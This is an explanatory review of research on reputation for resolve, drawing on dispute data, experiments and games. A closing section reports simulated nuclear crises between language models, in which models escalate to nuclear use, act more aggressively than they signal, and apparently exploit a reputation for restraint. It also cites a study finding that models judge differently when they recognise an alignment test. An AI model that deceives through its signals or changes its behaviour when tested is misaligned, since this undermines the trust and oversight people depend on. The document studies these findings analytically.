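The result held in a separate dataset of international crises, when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared each pair of states only with itself in other years, and when they dropped targets with no dispute in the previous ten years. The last check partly answers Fearon's objection to Huth, because it compares states that yielded with states that had been in disputes and behaved differently. Yielding had a smaller effect than many of the measures of power and interest that Press would emphasize, but its effect was slightly larger than the difference between a pair that includes a full dictatorship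 and a pair of full democracies.

In a hypothetical case where a neighbor normally has a 1 percent chance of starting a dispute in a given year, a state's recent retreat doubles that chance to about 2 percent, and the neighbor will still almost certainly do nothing. A state with ten such neighbors has more to worry about, because its chance of facing at least one challenge rises from about 10 percent to 18 percent.

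After a retreat, challenges also became more likely from countries other than the one that had won the concession. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo removed that country from the data, a retreat still raised the chance of a challenge from the others by about 60 percent.

The effect of yielding carried over less from one issue to another. A state that had yielded over territory the year before was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge as one that had not done so in ten years. Yielding over other matters had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, which chance could explain. Disputes over who should govern a country showed much the same pattern as territorial ones, but disputes over policy did not, perhaps because that category covers so many different quarrels.

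A change of leader made no detectable difference to the extra risk states faced after backing down. In her 2018 article *Reexamining Reputation for Resolve*, Danielle Lupton found a larger role for leaders. She measured how long it took for a challenger's leader to start another crisis with the same target. Leaders who had responded more forcefully to earlier crises went longer without a new challenge, and the effect was less consistent when she credited the response to the state instead. The two results are compatible, because Lupton studied forceful responses and repeat challengers, while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's test concerned retreats and included new challengers. A new leader may face more challenges because a predecessor backed down, yet get less protection from a predecessor's forceful responses than that predecessor did.

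### What happened to states that won

States without a victory in the previous ten years were 50 percent more likely to face a challenge than states that had won the year before. The benefit of victory disappears without the control for past activity, probably because states that win wars also tend to get into a lot of disputes.

The comparison concerns victories, so it is weak evidence on whether a state gains by fighting when it may lose or get stuck. In *Dovish Reputation Theory*, the political scientist Joshua Schwartz argues that fighting can make a country weary of war and so reduce its resolve in the next dispute. Foreign governments can see this weariness and adjust their expectations. Schwartz tested the idea with party manifestos, data on militarized disputes, survey experiments that included British members of Parliament, and case studies of the First World War and the first Iraq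 war. He found that past conflict can reduce a state's later resolve, but also that backing down does harm when other things are equal. His results suggest that both fighting and backing down can damage a state's reputation.

### Mercer, Press and Schelling against the results

| Result | Press | Mercer | Schelling's strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that yield face more challenges | Against | Against | For |
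| Recent victors face fewer challenges | Against | For | For |
| Countries outside the dispute also challenge states that yielded | Against | Against | For |
| Yielding on other matters has no clear effect on territorial challenges | For | For | Against |

Schelling's view does best in the table. His strong claim was that a retreat anywhere weakens a state's commitments everywhere, but the results support only the narrower claim that giving up territory invites demands for more. Truman could have used that narrower claim in 1950 to argue that other borders were in danger, but less easily to argue that every American promise was in danger too.

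Press can partly defend his view, because he limited his main claim to crises and these data concern what happens before a crisis begins. But if retreats double the number of challenges, it is hard to maintain his conclusion that fighting for a reputation is wasteful.

He could also explain the benefit of victory without appealing to resolve. The study measures power by each country's share of population, industry and military resources, which leaves out the skill of its generals that a victory shows. Rivals might leave a recent victor alone because they have learned that its army is better than they thought, which would be a judgment of power rather than resolve. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo accept that victory may create a reputation for strength as well as for resolve.

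The higher rate of challenges against states that back down is a problem for Mercer's argument. If most challengers expected the circumstances behind a retreat to last, as Jagow did with Russia in 1914, Mercer could be right about how observers explain retreats but wrong that retreats are harmless.

### Other explanations for the pattern

The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain objects in *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016) that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo define reputation as what others think of a state's willingness to risk war, but measure whether the state won or lost its last dispute. For the results to be about reputation, she argues, governments everywhere would have to draw the same conclusion from a dispute, when even the participants often cannot agree on who won. That requirement is too strong, because an average effect needs only enough governments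 to tend toward the same conclusion. But she is right that the data do not show what any government thought. The study observes challenges, and the beliefs behind them have to be inferred.

She adds that resolve comes in several kinds. A government may be willing to start bombing but unwilling to take heavy losses afterward, as she thinks the United States was in Libya in 2011. By her count, the United States carried out every threat it made in crises between 1945 and 2007 to force another state to change its behavior, yet most such threats failed after the Cold War. Saddam Hussein resisted even though the American record of carrying out threats had convinced him that the United States would attack, because he doubted that it would accept heavy losses.

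Myrick and Wang (2026) study whether American conduct over Ukraine affects deterrence over Taiwan, and they identify two steps by which a defender's reputation could carry over from one crisis to another. A new challenger has to reassess the defender because of what it did in the earlier crisis, and then use that judgment to predict what the defender would do in a different one. Data on disputes record the earlier crisis and any later challenge, but neither of these steps.

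Some lasting weakness could also produce the whole pattern, even if challengers never consulted the record. Suppose half of 200 states have a weakness that the controls miss, such as a divided government, and that 60 of the weak states and 10 of the others yield in a dispute. Whether or not it yielded, each weak state has a 5 percent chance of facing a new challenge the next year, and each of the others has a 1 percent chance. States that yielded will then face challenges 4.4 percent of the time, twice the 2.2 percent rate for states that did not, even though challengers responded only to the weakness.

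The weakness has to be severe to have this effect. In the example, it makes a state six times as likely to yield and five times as likely to face a challenge. If it only doubled each chance, from 10 to 20 percent and from 1 to 2 percent, challenges would be just 13 percent more common after a retreat. Comparing each pair of states with itself at different times rules out permanent weaknesses as the explanation, but not temporary ones, like a bad harvest or an unpopular war.

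The strong link between territorial retreats and territorial challenges is some evidence against general weakness as the cause, because a generally weak state should face demands of every kind. But the link could have a more specific cause, such as the number of borders a state has in dispute. A state with several disputed borders has more occasions to give up land and also faces more demands for it, whatever its neighbors think of its resolve.

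The true penalty for backing down may also be larger than the figures suggest, because leaders will avoid the retreats they expect to be most damaging. Dafoe and colleagues raised the same selection problem about crises. Nobody knows how far this selection offsets the effect of hidden weakness.

None of these figures shows whether the challengers judged their targets correctly. Finding out would require following each new dispute to its end to see whether states that had yielded before yielded again. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's main result concerns only whether a dispute began, so Argentina's invasion of the Falklands fits it even though Argentina misjudged Britain.

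## Experiments: what human observers do with a record

Data on disputes show when one state challenged another, but not what the challenger believed. In an experiment, researchers can ask participants what they believe, and can give two groups accounts of a crisis that differ in a single detail, such as whether a country had backed down before. Press could not compare Khrushchev with an identical leader who had never dropped a deadline, but an experimenter can invent both leaders and randomly assign each reader to one of them. If the groups are large, any sizable difference in their predictions will come from the record.

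### When observers already know the power and the stakes

*How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, 2019) is the most direct test of Press's argument. In this conjoint experiment, American participants compared pairs of countries and judged which was more likely to stand firm. The countries differed in many features at once, which varied at random and included military capabilities, stakes in the dispute, form of government, relationship with the United States and the leader's background. Participants also learned whether each country had mobilized troops, made a public threat or done nothing so far, and whether it had stood firm or backed down in an earlier crisis, under the same leader or a different one.

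Because the features were random, countries with firm records were no more likely than others to have strong armies or a lot at stake. The effect of the record is how much more often participants chose a country that had stood firm than one that had backed down, averaged over the other features. If participants had judged as Press thinks leaders do, this effect would have been about zero, but Kertzer and colleagues found that participants relied heavily on past actions as well as on capabilities, stakes and current signals. Participants also thought democracies less resolute than autocracies, which contradicts a well-known theory that democratic threats are especially believable.

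Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argued that observers often use a rival's past to work out its interests. These participants already knew whether the stakes were high or low and still used the record, so they probably took it as evidence of something besides interests, such as a general tendency to stand firm.

Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018), measured how large the effect can be when the record is simple and clear. In August 2014 they recruited 1,804 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each read a short invented story about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B, and estimated how likely A was to back down. If A had backed down in its last two disputes with B, readers gave it on average a 35 percent chance of standing firm this time. If it had stood firm in both, they gave it 80 percent.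 The 45-point gap was about the same whether A was stronger than B, weaker or equally strong. However, the experiment did not vary how much A cared about the territory, so readers may have used the record partly to guess at A's interests.

Readers of a story about nameless countries have little besides a country's record to judge it by. In February 2015, Renshon and colleagues repeated the experiment with a detailed scenario inspired by a war game at the Brookings Institution. In the scenario, Iran had walked out of nuclear talks, terrorists it backed had killed American tourists and nuclear scientists, and the United States had blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. A record of standing firm still raised the estimated chance that Iran would stand firm again from 32 to 66 percent.

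These changes are big, but not necessarily too big. In the *s* + *d* model, suppose that resolute states stand firm 73 percent of the time in neutral circumstances and irresolute ones 27 percent, and that the observer starts with even odds. An unbiased observer should then expect a state to stand firm with probability 0.68 after seeing it do so twice, and 0.32 after seeing it retreat twice. That gap of about 35 points is almost the same as the one for Iran. A gap of 45 points would be reasonable if the two types stood firm about 77 and 23 percent of the time. An experiment with invented disputes cannot show whether real states differ that much.

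### Leaders and states

Half of the readers learned that Country A had the same leader as in the earlier disputes, and the other half learned that it had a new one. Renshon and colleagues expected sensible observers to attribute a country's record to whoever makes its decisions, so they also varied whether the leader had complete control over foreign policy or very little.

When A had a new leader, its record still moved estimates by 35 points, so readers attached most of the record to the country. When the leader had stayed, the record moved estimates by about 20 points more. This extra effect was larger for powerful leaders in both scenarios:

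| Effect on the estimated chance of standing firm, in percentage points | Countries A and B | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| A firm record instead of a record of backing down | 45 | 34 |
| Extra effect if the leader is the same and has little influence | 16 | 5 |
| Extra effect if the leader is the same and has great influence | 24 | 11 |

Readers made only a small allowance for how much power the leader had. The 16 points for a leader with very little control look like correspondence bias, because such a leader could hardly have decided whether the country stood firm. But he did have some control, and readers may have assumed that if he had stayed in office, so had the generals or the party behind him.

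The figures for Iran are less certain than those for the unnamed countries. Renshon and colleagues found that the record had an effect of 38 points under a new Iranian leader and a larger effect when the leader had stayed, which is hard to reconcile with an overall effect of 34 points.

Lupton's experiments give individual leaders a larger role. In her doctoral thesis, *Leaders, Perceptions, and Reputations for Resolve* (Lupton, 2014), she reports that participants were more likely to look for information about a leader than about the state, and that the leader's behavior affected their judgments even when she accounted for the state's characteristics. An experiment in her 2020 book, *Reputation for Resolve*, followed an invented leader through three stages of a dispute. According to the chapter *How Leader-Specific Reputations Form and Change across Repeated Interactions*, participants'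 first impressions of the leader were strongly related to their later ones.

A second experiment, which Lupton reports in *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*, introduced a new leader. Only two facts about the state, its existing reputation and its interest in the issue, consistently affected how participants judged the new leader. The leader's own words and conduct also mattered a great deal, whatever the predecessor had done. A state's record therefore seems to give its next leader a starting reputation, which the leader can then change.

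These results are compatible with Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's finding that a change of leader made no detectable difference to the risk after a retreat. In the experiment with nameless countries, nearly two-thirds of the record's effect remained after a change of leader. If a retreat raised a neighbor's chance of starting a dispute from 1 to 2 percent a year, and a new leader removed a third of the added risk, the chance would still be about 1.7 percent. Distinguishing that from 2 percent would require data on a great many disputes.

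In Lupton's first experiment, participants also judged leaders who talked tough and then backed down to be more resolute than leaders who talked softly and backed down, as Brian Blankenship notes in a discussion of her book (Debs, Blankenship and colleagues 2023, *Roundtable Review 14-12*). Under past actions theory, backing down after a threat should do more harm than backing down without one. Blankenship suggests that a failed bluff might make a leader seem dishonest instead of irresolute, so that observers discount the leader's words but not the leader's willingness to fight.

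### Playing for money

People who read a vignette lose nothing if they misjudge the country in it, but Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, had Princeton students play a version of the chain-store game for money. Each defender faced four or eight entrants in turn, and each entrant could see how the defender had responded to earlier challenges. One defender in three was "committed", meaning that they earned more by fighting than by giving in. The others earned 300 points when an entrant stayed out, 160 when they gave in to a challenge and 70 when they fought.

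In theory, uncommitted defenders facing eight entrants should always fight the first three, and those entrants should expect this and stay out. In practice, most of the first entrants challenged, and most uncommitted defenders gave in to them. Even after playing the whole sequence four times, uncommitted defenders in the longer game still gave in to the first entrant about half the time. Nearly half of the defenders never tried to build a reputation, while others kept bluffing until the second-to-last entrant, past the point where it was profitable.

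Uncommitted defenders who fought did so mostly for the sake of later rounds. When the game had only one entrant, they fought just 8 percent of the time. But defenders facing eight entrants were less likely to fight the first one than defenders facing four, although theory predicts that more later rounds should make them keener to build a reputation.

Entrants relied heavily on the record. Most challenged a defender who had already given in, and from the third round on they were much less likely to challenge one who never had. Defenders who fought the first entrant earned less in that round but more in later ones.

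The entrants were also right to use the record, because uncommitted defenders who gave in early tended to give in again. All uncommitted defenders had the same payoffs, so their circumstances in the game do not explain why some regularly gave in and others regularly fought. The players themselves differed in some lasting way, though perhaps more in foresight than in courage. One student advised future players to pick "whatever option gives you 160 every time", apparently without considering that giving in would attract more challenges.

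This short-sightedness made the record more informative than it is in theory. If every uncommitted defender fought the first entrant, a fight would leave the chance that the defender was committed at one in three. If half of them give in, a fight raises that chance to one in two.

The game is a weak test of Press's theory, because entrants could tell a committed defender from an uncommitted one only by the record. Each round also repeated the same situation, so the game does not show whether a record carries over to a different situation.

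### Whether wishes shape explanations

No published experiment seems to test Mercer's main claim directly. To test it, a researcher would describe the same act by a foreign state to all participants, vary whether the act helped or hurt their own country, and ask them why the state had done it. The researcher should also separately vary whether the state was an ally or an adversary, and ask participants what it would do in a different dispute.

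The conjoint experiment varied whether a country was an ally or an adversary of the United States. Such data could show whether retreating hurts an ally's reputation more than an adversary's, as Mercer predicts. But participants only predicted what countries would do, without explaining the countries' past conduct.

The experiment on Iran provides weak evidence against Mercer. American readers presumably wanted Iran to back down, so Mercer would expect them to attribute its retreats to circumstances and think no less of its resolve. Yet those who read about two Iranian retreats gave Iran only a 32 percent chance of standing firm, slightly less than readers gave Country A after two retreats. The evidence is weak because every reader learned of either two retreats or two stands, so we don't know what they would have predicted without a record. They may also have blamed the retreats on circumstances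 that they expected to last, as Jagow did in 1914.

Jervis and his co-authors noticed the same gap in the wider literature, which they call "thin on the psychology of the perceiver" in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*. Kathleen Powers raises a similar point about Lupton's book in the roundtable. People tend to hold on to their beliefs and notice the evidence that fits them, which could explain why first impressions of a leader last. She suggests this could also explain why Khrushchev paid attention to Eisenhower's firmness over Taiwan but apparently overlooked his irresolution over Iraq.

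Another gap concerns the circumstances of the earlier act. In the experiment on Countries A and B, Renshon and colleagues varied the present balance of power, not the balance at the time of the earlier act. Blankenship makes a related criticism of Lupton's work, pointing out that a leader who once stood firm over a minor issue, or against a stronger opponent, has revealed more than one who had an easy choice. To find out whether observers allow enough for past pressure, researchers would have to vary that pressure, as Jones and Harris did when they told some readers that the writer had no choice.

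*Resolve in international politics* (Kertzer, 2019) argues that resolve comes from the interaction between an actor's traits and the stakes. If so, a state's firmness over something it cared about may be a poor guide to how it will act when less is at stake.

A record can also affect a crisis through what each side thinks the other believes. A state that believes its rival is resolute may become less willing to fight. The rival may expect this and become more willing, which gives the first state another reason to yield. *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* reports an experiment on "quasi-elites" in which such reasoning often accounted for 40 to 70 percent of the effect of reputation. An observer may therefore expect a state with a firm record to stand firm mainly because others will give way to it, which is a judgment about its situation as much as its character.

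### Citizens and leaders in a crisis

The vignettes are good evidence that ordinary people use a record when they are shown one, but much weaker evidence about leaders in a crisis. Press could accept most of these results, because he thinks people reason more carefully when the stakes are high, and Renshon and colleagues paid their first group of readers at most a dollar each.

Renshon and colleagues expect leaders to be better than the public at working out who controls a rival's policy, so they think the difference between strong and weak leaders would be larger among elites. They also admit that leaders' greater knowledge might displace inferences from the past, which is close to Press's claim.

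Kertzer and colleagues repeated part of their research with 89 current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. According to Kertzer, 64 percent of them had served on its Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee. They agreed with the American public about signals such as mobilizing troops, and they also considered democracies less resolute than autocracies. This is some evidence that politicians and citizens judge resolve in similar ways. But the agreement that Kertzer and colleagues report does not extend to past actions, which are the focus of Press's theory.

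Vignettes can also exaggerate the effect of a record by making people read it. In the experiment on Countries A and B, 82 percent of readers could recall all four of the details that varied. Lupton let participants choose which information to open, and they opened less as the dispute went on. Powers notes that nearly 87 percent looked at the leader's statements in the first stage, but only 60 percent looked at the leader's behavior in the second and 45 percent in the third. If a record shifts its readers' answers by 45 points but only 45 percent of people read it, the average shift is about 20 points. A president with an hour to decide may not ask about a rival's past, even if the foreign ministry has staff to look it up.

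Finally, the experimenter decides in advance what the record was. Participants read that a country "backed down", whereas Western officials had to decide whether Khrushchev's first dropped deadline over Berlin was a retreat. The phrase "stood firm" is also ambiguous, because it can describe either an easy success or a long, losing war. That difference matters if war weariness can reduce a country's later resolve, as Schwartz argues. According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice*, he expects more war weariness when the aim is to overthrow a government, when few direct security interests are at stake, when losses are heavy or when the war ends in defeat.

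## Simulated crises: AI models judging each other's records

In the experiments with invented crises, readers made forecasts that nobody acted on. But AI models can play a crisis through to its end, and a researcher can have them write down what they expect of the rival before every move. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play such crises against each other (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash). Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

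### How the games worked

Each player led one of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modeled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, it assessed its rival's credibility and forecast the rival's next action. It then chose a signal announcing what it intended to do and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both players moved at once, and neither saw the other's signal until the turn was over.

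The actions formed a ladder of 30 steps. The models saw only verbal descriptions, but Payne gave each step a score. Surrender scored −95, all-out conventional war 100, a first nuclear strike on a military target 450, and a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities 1000. The side that escalated further usually gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game outright, so the rules rewarded escalation. No model chose any of the eight steps that involved a concession.

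Before each move, a model saw what its rival had signaled and done over the last five turns. If the rival had taken a nuclear action that went far beyond its signal, a reminder of it lasted longer and gradually faded. This memory covered only the current game, so a model could not learn from how its rival had played in earlier ones. Any action at the nuclear level also had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally rising by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

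### GPT-5.2 with and without a deadline

Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the deadline won.

| Model | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
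| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was by far the most restrained of the three. The median of its highest action in each game was 175, which means moving nuclear weapons forward without using them. With a deadline, the median was 900, which falls between a threat to destroy the rival's cities and a final warning. It used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline (a game against itself counts as two) and in all eight deadline games.

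The deadline hardly changed how the other two models played. This is a problem for the *s* + *d* model, which assumes that a given pressure affects every type equally. An observer who knew how strongly deadlines affected Claude and Gemini would have badly misjudged GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.2's opponents took its restraint for a lasting trait. In one open-ended game, Claude described GPT-5.2's side as "systematic bluffers" and kept escalating, which worked. The same inference failed in a scenario with a 12-turn deadline. On turn 11, Claude was close to winning and wrote that GPT-5.2's earlier nuclear signals, which had led to nothing, suggested "internal constraints on nuclear use". It added that desperation might override those constraints, but forecast only a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion. Instead, GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won.

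### Regime Survival, turns 17 to 19

The clearest example comes from a game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini in a scenario called Regime Survival. Both sides had 20 turns and were told that the enemy meant to overthrow their government, and that when the alternative was national annihilation, "all options must be considered".

On turn 17, GPT-5.2 signaled that it would move nuclear weapons forward (175) and did so. By turn 18 it was losing territory, and it signaled a nuclear threat (350) but launched only a conventional assault (80).

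Before turn 19, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2 had "a consistent pattern of 'say-do' gaps". It forecast all-out conventional war (100), partly because it expected GPT-5.2 to fear Gemini's nuclear superiority, which Gemini put at 95 percent. It also reasoned that a full nuclear war would be economic suicide for GPT-5.2, and decided to call its bluff.

GPT-5.2 signaled and then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes (725), which it described as limited to military targets in the disputed territory. The accident rule then raised the action by three steps, the maximum, to an attack on the capital and population centers (1000), and the game ended. Some of Payne's notes give 1000 as GPT-5.2's own choice, but the main text makes clear that it chose 725. Gemini's forecast was therefore 625 points too low even before the accident, compared with its average error of 149 over the tournament.

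Gemini used both kinds of evidence at issue in the debate between Mercer and Press. It cited its rival's record and, as Press would expect, compared the two sides' nuclear forces. Both led it to forecast restraint. It seems to have given too little weight to what GPT-5.2 stood to lose, which also matters in Press's theory. In another deadline game, Gemini wrote that its rival's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but then forecast another threat.

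The first 18 turns should have given Gemini very little evidence about how its rival would act at the end of the game. A rival that is always restrained and one that is restrained only until defeat is near would behave alike while the deadline is far off, as with the early price wars in Kreps and Wilson's model.

### Why GPT-5.2 changed

Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation for restraint, though he leaves open whether it meant to. In King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, he goes further and says all three models "actively cultivate reputations, then exploit them". If GPT-5.2 did that here, it held back for 18 turns to catch Gemini off guard on the nineteenth.

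GPT-5.2 did not mention a plan to deceive Gemini in the reasons it wrote on turn 19. It wrote that it was losing on territory, that only one more turn remained, and that it had to match the larger nuclear attack it expected from Gemini. A model counting on surprise would be unlikely to expect its opponent to be about to launch its own nuclear campaign. GPT-5.2's signal on turn 19 was also honest, although this proves little because Gemini could not see it in time. A plan to deceive Gemini would most likely have appeared in the reasoning for turn 18, when GPT-5.2 threatened much more than it did, but Payne does not quote that reasoning.

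GPT-5.2 could reason about deceiving a rival. After an accidental escalation in a game against Claude, it noted that Claude might now think it unpredictable, and it saw this as an opportunity. But it never described unpredictability as its strategy, whereas Gemini did so on 29 percent of turns. When GPT-5.2's actions differed from its signals, they were more often milder than harsher.

The transcripts better support a stable rule, something like "escalate when defeat is about to become final". In one contest over mineral deposits, the side with more territory on turn 15 would win everything. On the last turn, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was behind and that "there is no future turn to recover". It called nuclear use extremely dangerous but said the alternative was certain defeat. It then made a limited nuclear strike and won. Nobody had threatened its government in this game, so the change did not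 require a threat to its survival.

On this reading, GPT-5.2's disposition did not change between the two kinds of game. The deadline was a new circumstance that triggered a rule GPT-5.2 had little reason to apply in the open-ended games. Disposition and circumstances would then explain the nuclear strikes together, because the disposition was a way of responding to circumstances.

But the rule cannot be quite that simple, because the models knew that the open-ended games also had a last possible turn, the 40th. Two games reached it, both involving GPT-5.2. In one, GPT-5.2 played itself, and the losing copy accepted a narrow defeat without either side going beyond nuclear signaling (125). Perhaps the rule applies only when the instructions describe defeat as total, or when the model is losing badly.

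Payne suspects that the restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the answers they like. Raters presumably reward caution, and Payne thinks this gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalating rather than an absolute ban. He points out that it never chose the top step of the ladder (both of its all-out attacks were accidents) and that it tried to spare civilians even when it used nuclear weapons. If he is right, part of its restraint carried over to the deadline games. But he had no access to OpenAI's training and cannot test the explanation.

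Payne's earlier study, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), offers some support for a rule that depends on whether a model is losing. In its military scenarios, every model tested took more risks when losing than when ahead. But the effect was strongest in Claude models, and a deadline hardly affected Claude in the tournament. The deadline may have made little difference because Claude already escalated sharply when it fell behind in open-ended games.

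### Claude's honesty at low stakes

Claude's record was misleading in a different way. Its actions that scored below 200 matched its signals 84 percent of the time. Between 200 and 500, only 27 percent matched, and 70 percent were more aggressive than Claude had announced. Above 500, 60 percent were more aggressive than announced. An opponent who saw Claude keep its word at low scores and expected the same at higher ones would usually have been wrong.

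Payne calls this a cunning strategy of building trust and then abusing it. The figures may exaggerate the contrast. In his overall measure of honesty, Payne counts an action as matching the signal if the two are within 50 points. If he used the same margin here, a model could announce sanctions (20), begin artillery exchanges and air strikes (60), and still count as honest. Among the nuclear steps, which are mostly 100 points or more apart, even a one-step difference usually counts as a mismatch. Sorting turns by the action also puts many of Claude's unexpected escalations into the higher groups.

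Still, differences of this size probably do not come from the scoring alone. On the last turn of one game, Claude signaled that it would move nuclear weapons forward (175) but instead threatened to destroy the rival's cities (850). Its record was consistent in one respect. It never chose all-out nuclear war at any level of pressure, with or without a deadline.

A worse record of carrying out threats did not make them less effective, at least immediately. GPT-5.2 made 241 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that" and often failed to follow through. Claude made 34 and was more likely to act on them. Yet opponents backed down the next turn after 27 percent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 percent of Claude's. This seems to fit Press's theory better than past actions theory, although the two models often faced each other and so did not threaten the same opponents.

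### Styles of play in a simpler game

Before the tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros had looked for lasting styles of play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma (*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, 2025). In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always scores more in a single round, but in a longer match it may provoke retaliation.

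Seven tournaments mixed language models with well-known strategies such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. In most of them, each round had a 10 or 25 percent chance of being the last, and in one the chance was 75 percent. Strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase, and those that scored badly could die out. The models made nearly 32,000 moves and gave a reason for each.

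Payne and Alloui-Cros found that each company's models played in a distinct way, which they call "strategic fingerprints". Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and punished those who defected. OpenAI's models cooperated even when it hurt them, and in one tournament Gemini eliminated them. Anthropic's Claude was the most forgiving, and often cooperated again after an opponent exploited it.

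Payne sees the same personalities in the nuclear crises as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma study. The resemblance is good for GPT-5.2 when there is no deadline. It is poor for Claude, which was the most forgiving player in the prisoner's dilemma but the most aggressive in the open-ended crises. The earlier study used Claude 3 Haiku and the later one used Claude Sonnet 4, so either the new game or the new model could explain the difference.

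### Limits of the tournament

The evidence for GPT-5.2's reversal comes from twelve games against other models. If the deadline had made no difference, there would have been about a 3 percent chance of all six of its wins coming in the deadline games. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the deadline's effect could easily be much smaller than it looks.

It is harder to know whether the deadline caused the change. Payne tied deadlines to particular stories rather than adding them at random, and in one of those stories the players read that success required "decisive nuclear action". He mentions that in earlier rounds of this scenario, without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 had held back despite the same warning. That is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, but he gives no figures for it.

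The models may also behave differently because they recognize a test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) asked 20 models whether to start a war, under two sets of instructions, while varying the chance of success, public support, deaths and economic cost. The models judged war differently when the instructions presented the question as a test of alignment, meaning whether an AI system's behavior fits human intentions. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that nobody should base policy on war games run with language models unless an auditable case shows that doing so is safe. He thinks such games are useful now for finding weaknesses in the models, which is closer to their use here.

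All three developers have since released newer models, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the tournament with them. Three other papers take up related questions but don't repeat Payne's comparison. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran every game in English, and examines whether another language makes models more restrained. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests newer models on decisions about escalation and arms control. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a new war game in which AI players led two nuclear powers with a border dispute.

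### Do AI observers share the human asymmetry?

Payne's accident rule gives some evidence about the first half of Mercer's claim, on an adversary's unwelcome acts. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model ever told its rival about one, and the rivals treated them as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error and cites Mercer.

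But GPT-5.2 may have been reasoning well. On turns when Claude's action scored above 200, Claude exceeded its signals roughly 65 percent of the time. If accidents occurred on about 10 percent of those turns, they explain only about 15 percent of the excesses, so an observer who assumed that Claude meant to escalate would usually have been right. The same assumption would have been much riskier with GPT-5.2, because that model exceeded its signals on only about 10 percent of all turns.

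The second half of Mercer's claim fits the simulations less well. GPT-5.2's retreats were welcome to its opponents, so Mercer would expect them to attribute the retreats to circumstances and not to a lack of resolve. But after one of these retreats, Claude concluded that the other side's leaders "lack true resolve". The adversary had earned a reputation for weakness, which Mercer says hardly ever happens.

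The instructions may have encouraged this. Payne required the models to rate the rival's credibility every turn and briefed them on its leader's character. GPT-5.2 once described Gemini's side as erratic, fond of dramatic gestures and dangerously tolerant of risk, almost exactly as the briefing had, on turn 3, when it had seen hardly any of Gemini's play. And because every model was given the record, the games don't test whether AI observers would look up a rival's past on their own, which is the question Press raises about leaders.

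Researchers have tested attribution in language models more directly, but mostly outside politics. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 accounts of an AI agent failing at a task for unclear reasons. They gave each account to a model twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer, and each time made it choose between a fault in the agent and an outside cause. People tend to blame circumstances for their own failures but blame other people for theirs. When two AI agents were working together, GPT-5.1 showed this pattern in 23 of 100 cases and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 31. When the agent had been working with a person, GPT-5.1 showed it in only 5, because it blamed the agent in nearly every case in either role. In most cases the models gave the same answer in both roles.

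Li and colleagues also used tasks whose failures had a known cause, so they could check whether the models' explanations were correct. On financial questions, three models got the cause right only 43 to 55 percent of the time. The researchers also trained a much smaller model to argue both sides before deciding, and it got 71 percent right. Training therefore seems to reduce the bias, at least in this kind of task.

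Other results are similarly mixed. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, scored GPT-4o at 0.18 for the fundamental attribution error in managerial decisions, where 0 is no bias and 1 is the maximum. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared 764 people with 800 agents based on a Llama model in a task for two partners. The agents had a smaller tendency to take credit for a good result more readily than blame for a bad one.

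A model's explanation of someone's conduct can also depend on who that person is. In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) asked three models to explain successes and failures by effort, ability, task difficulty or luck, while changing the person's name and background. The explanations differed by gender, race, religion and nationality. In Mercer's theory, explanations also depend on who acted, but the people in this study were not the models' allies or enemies.

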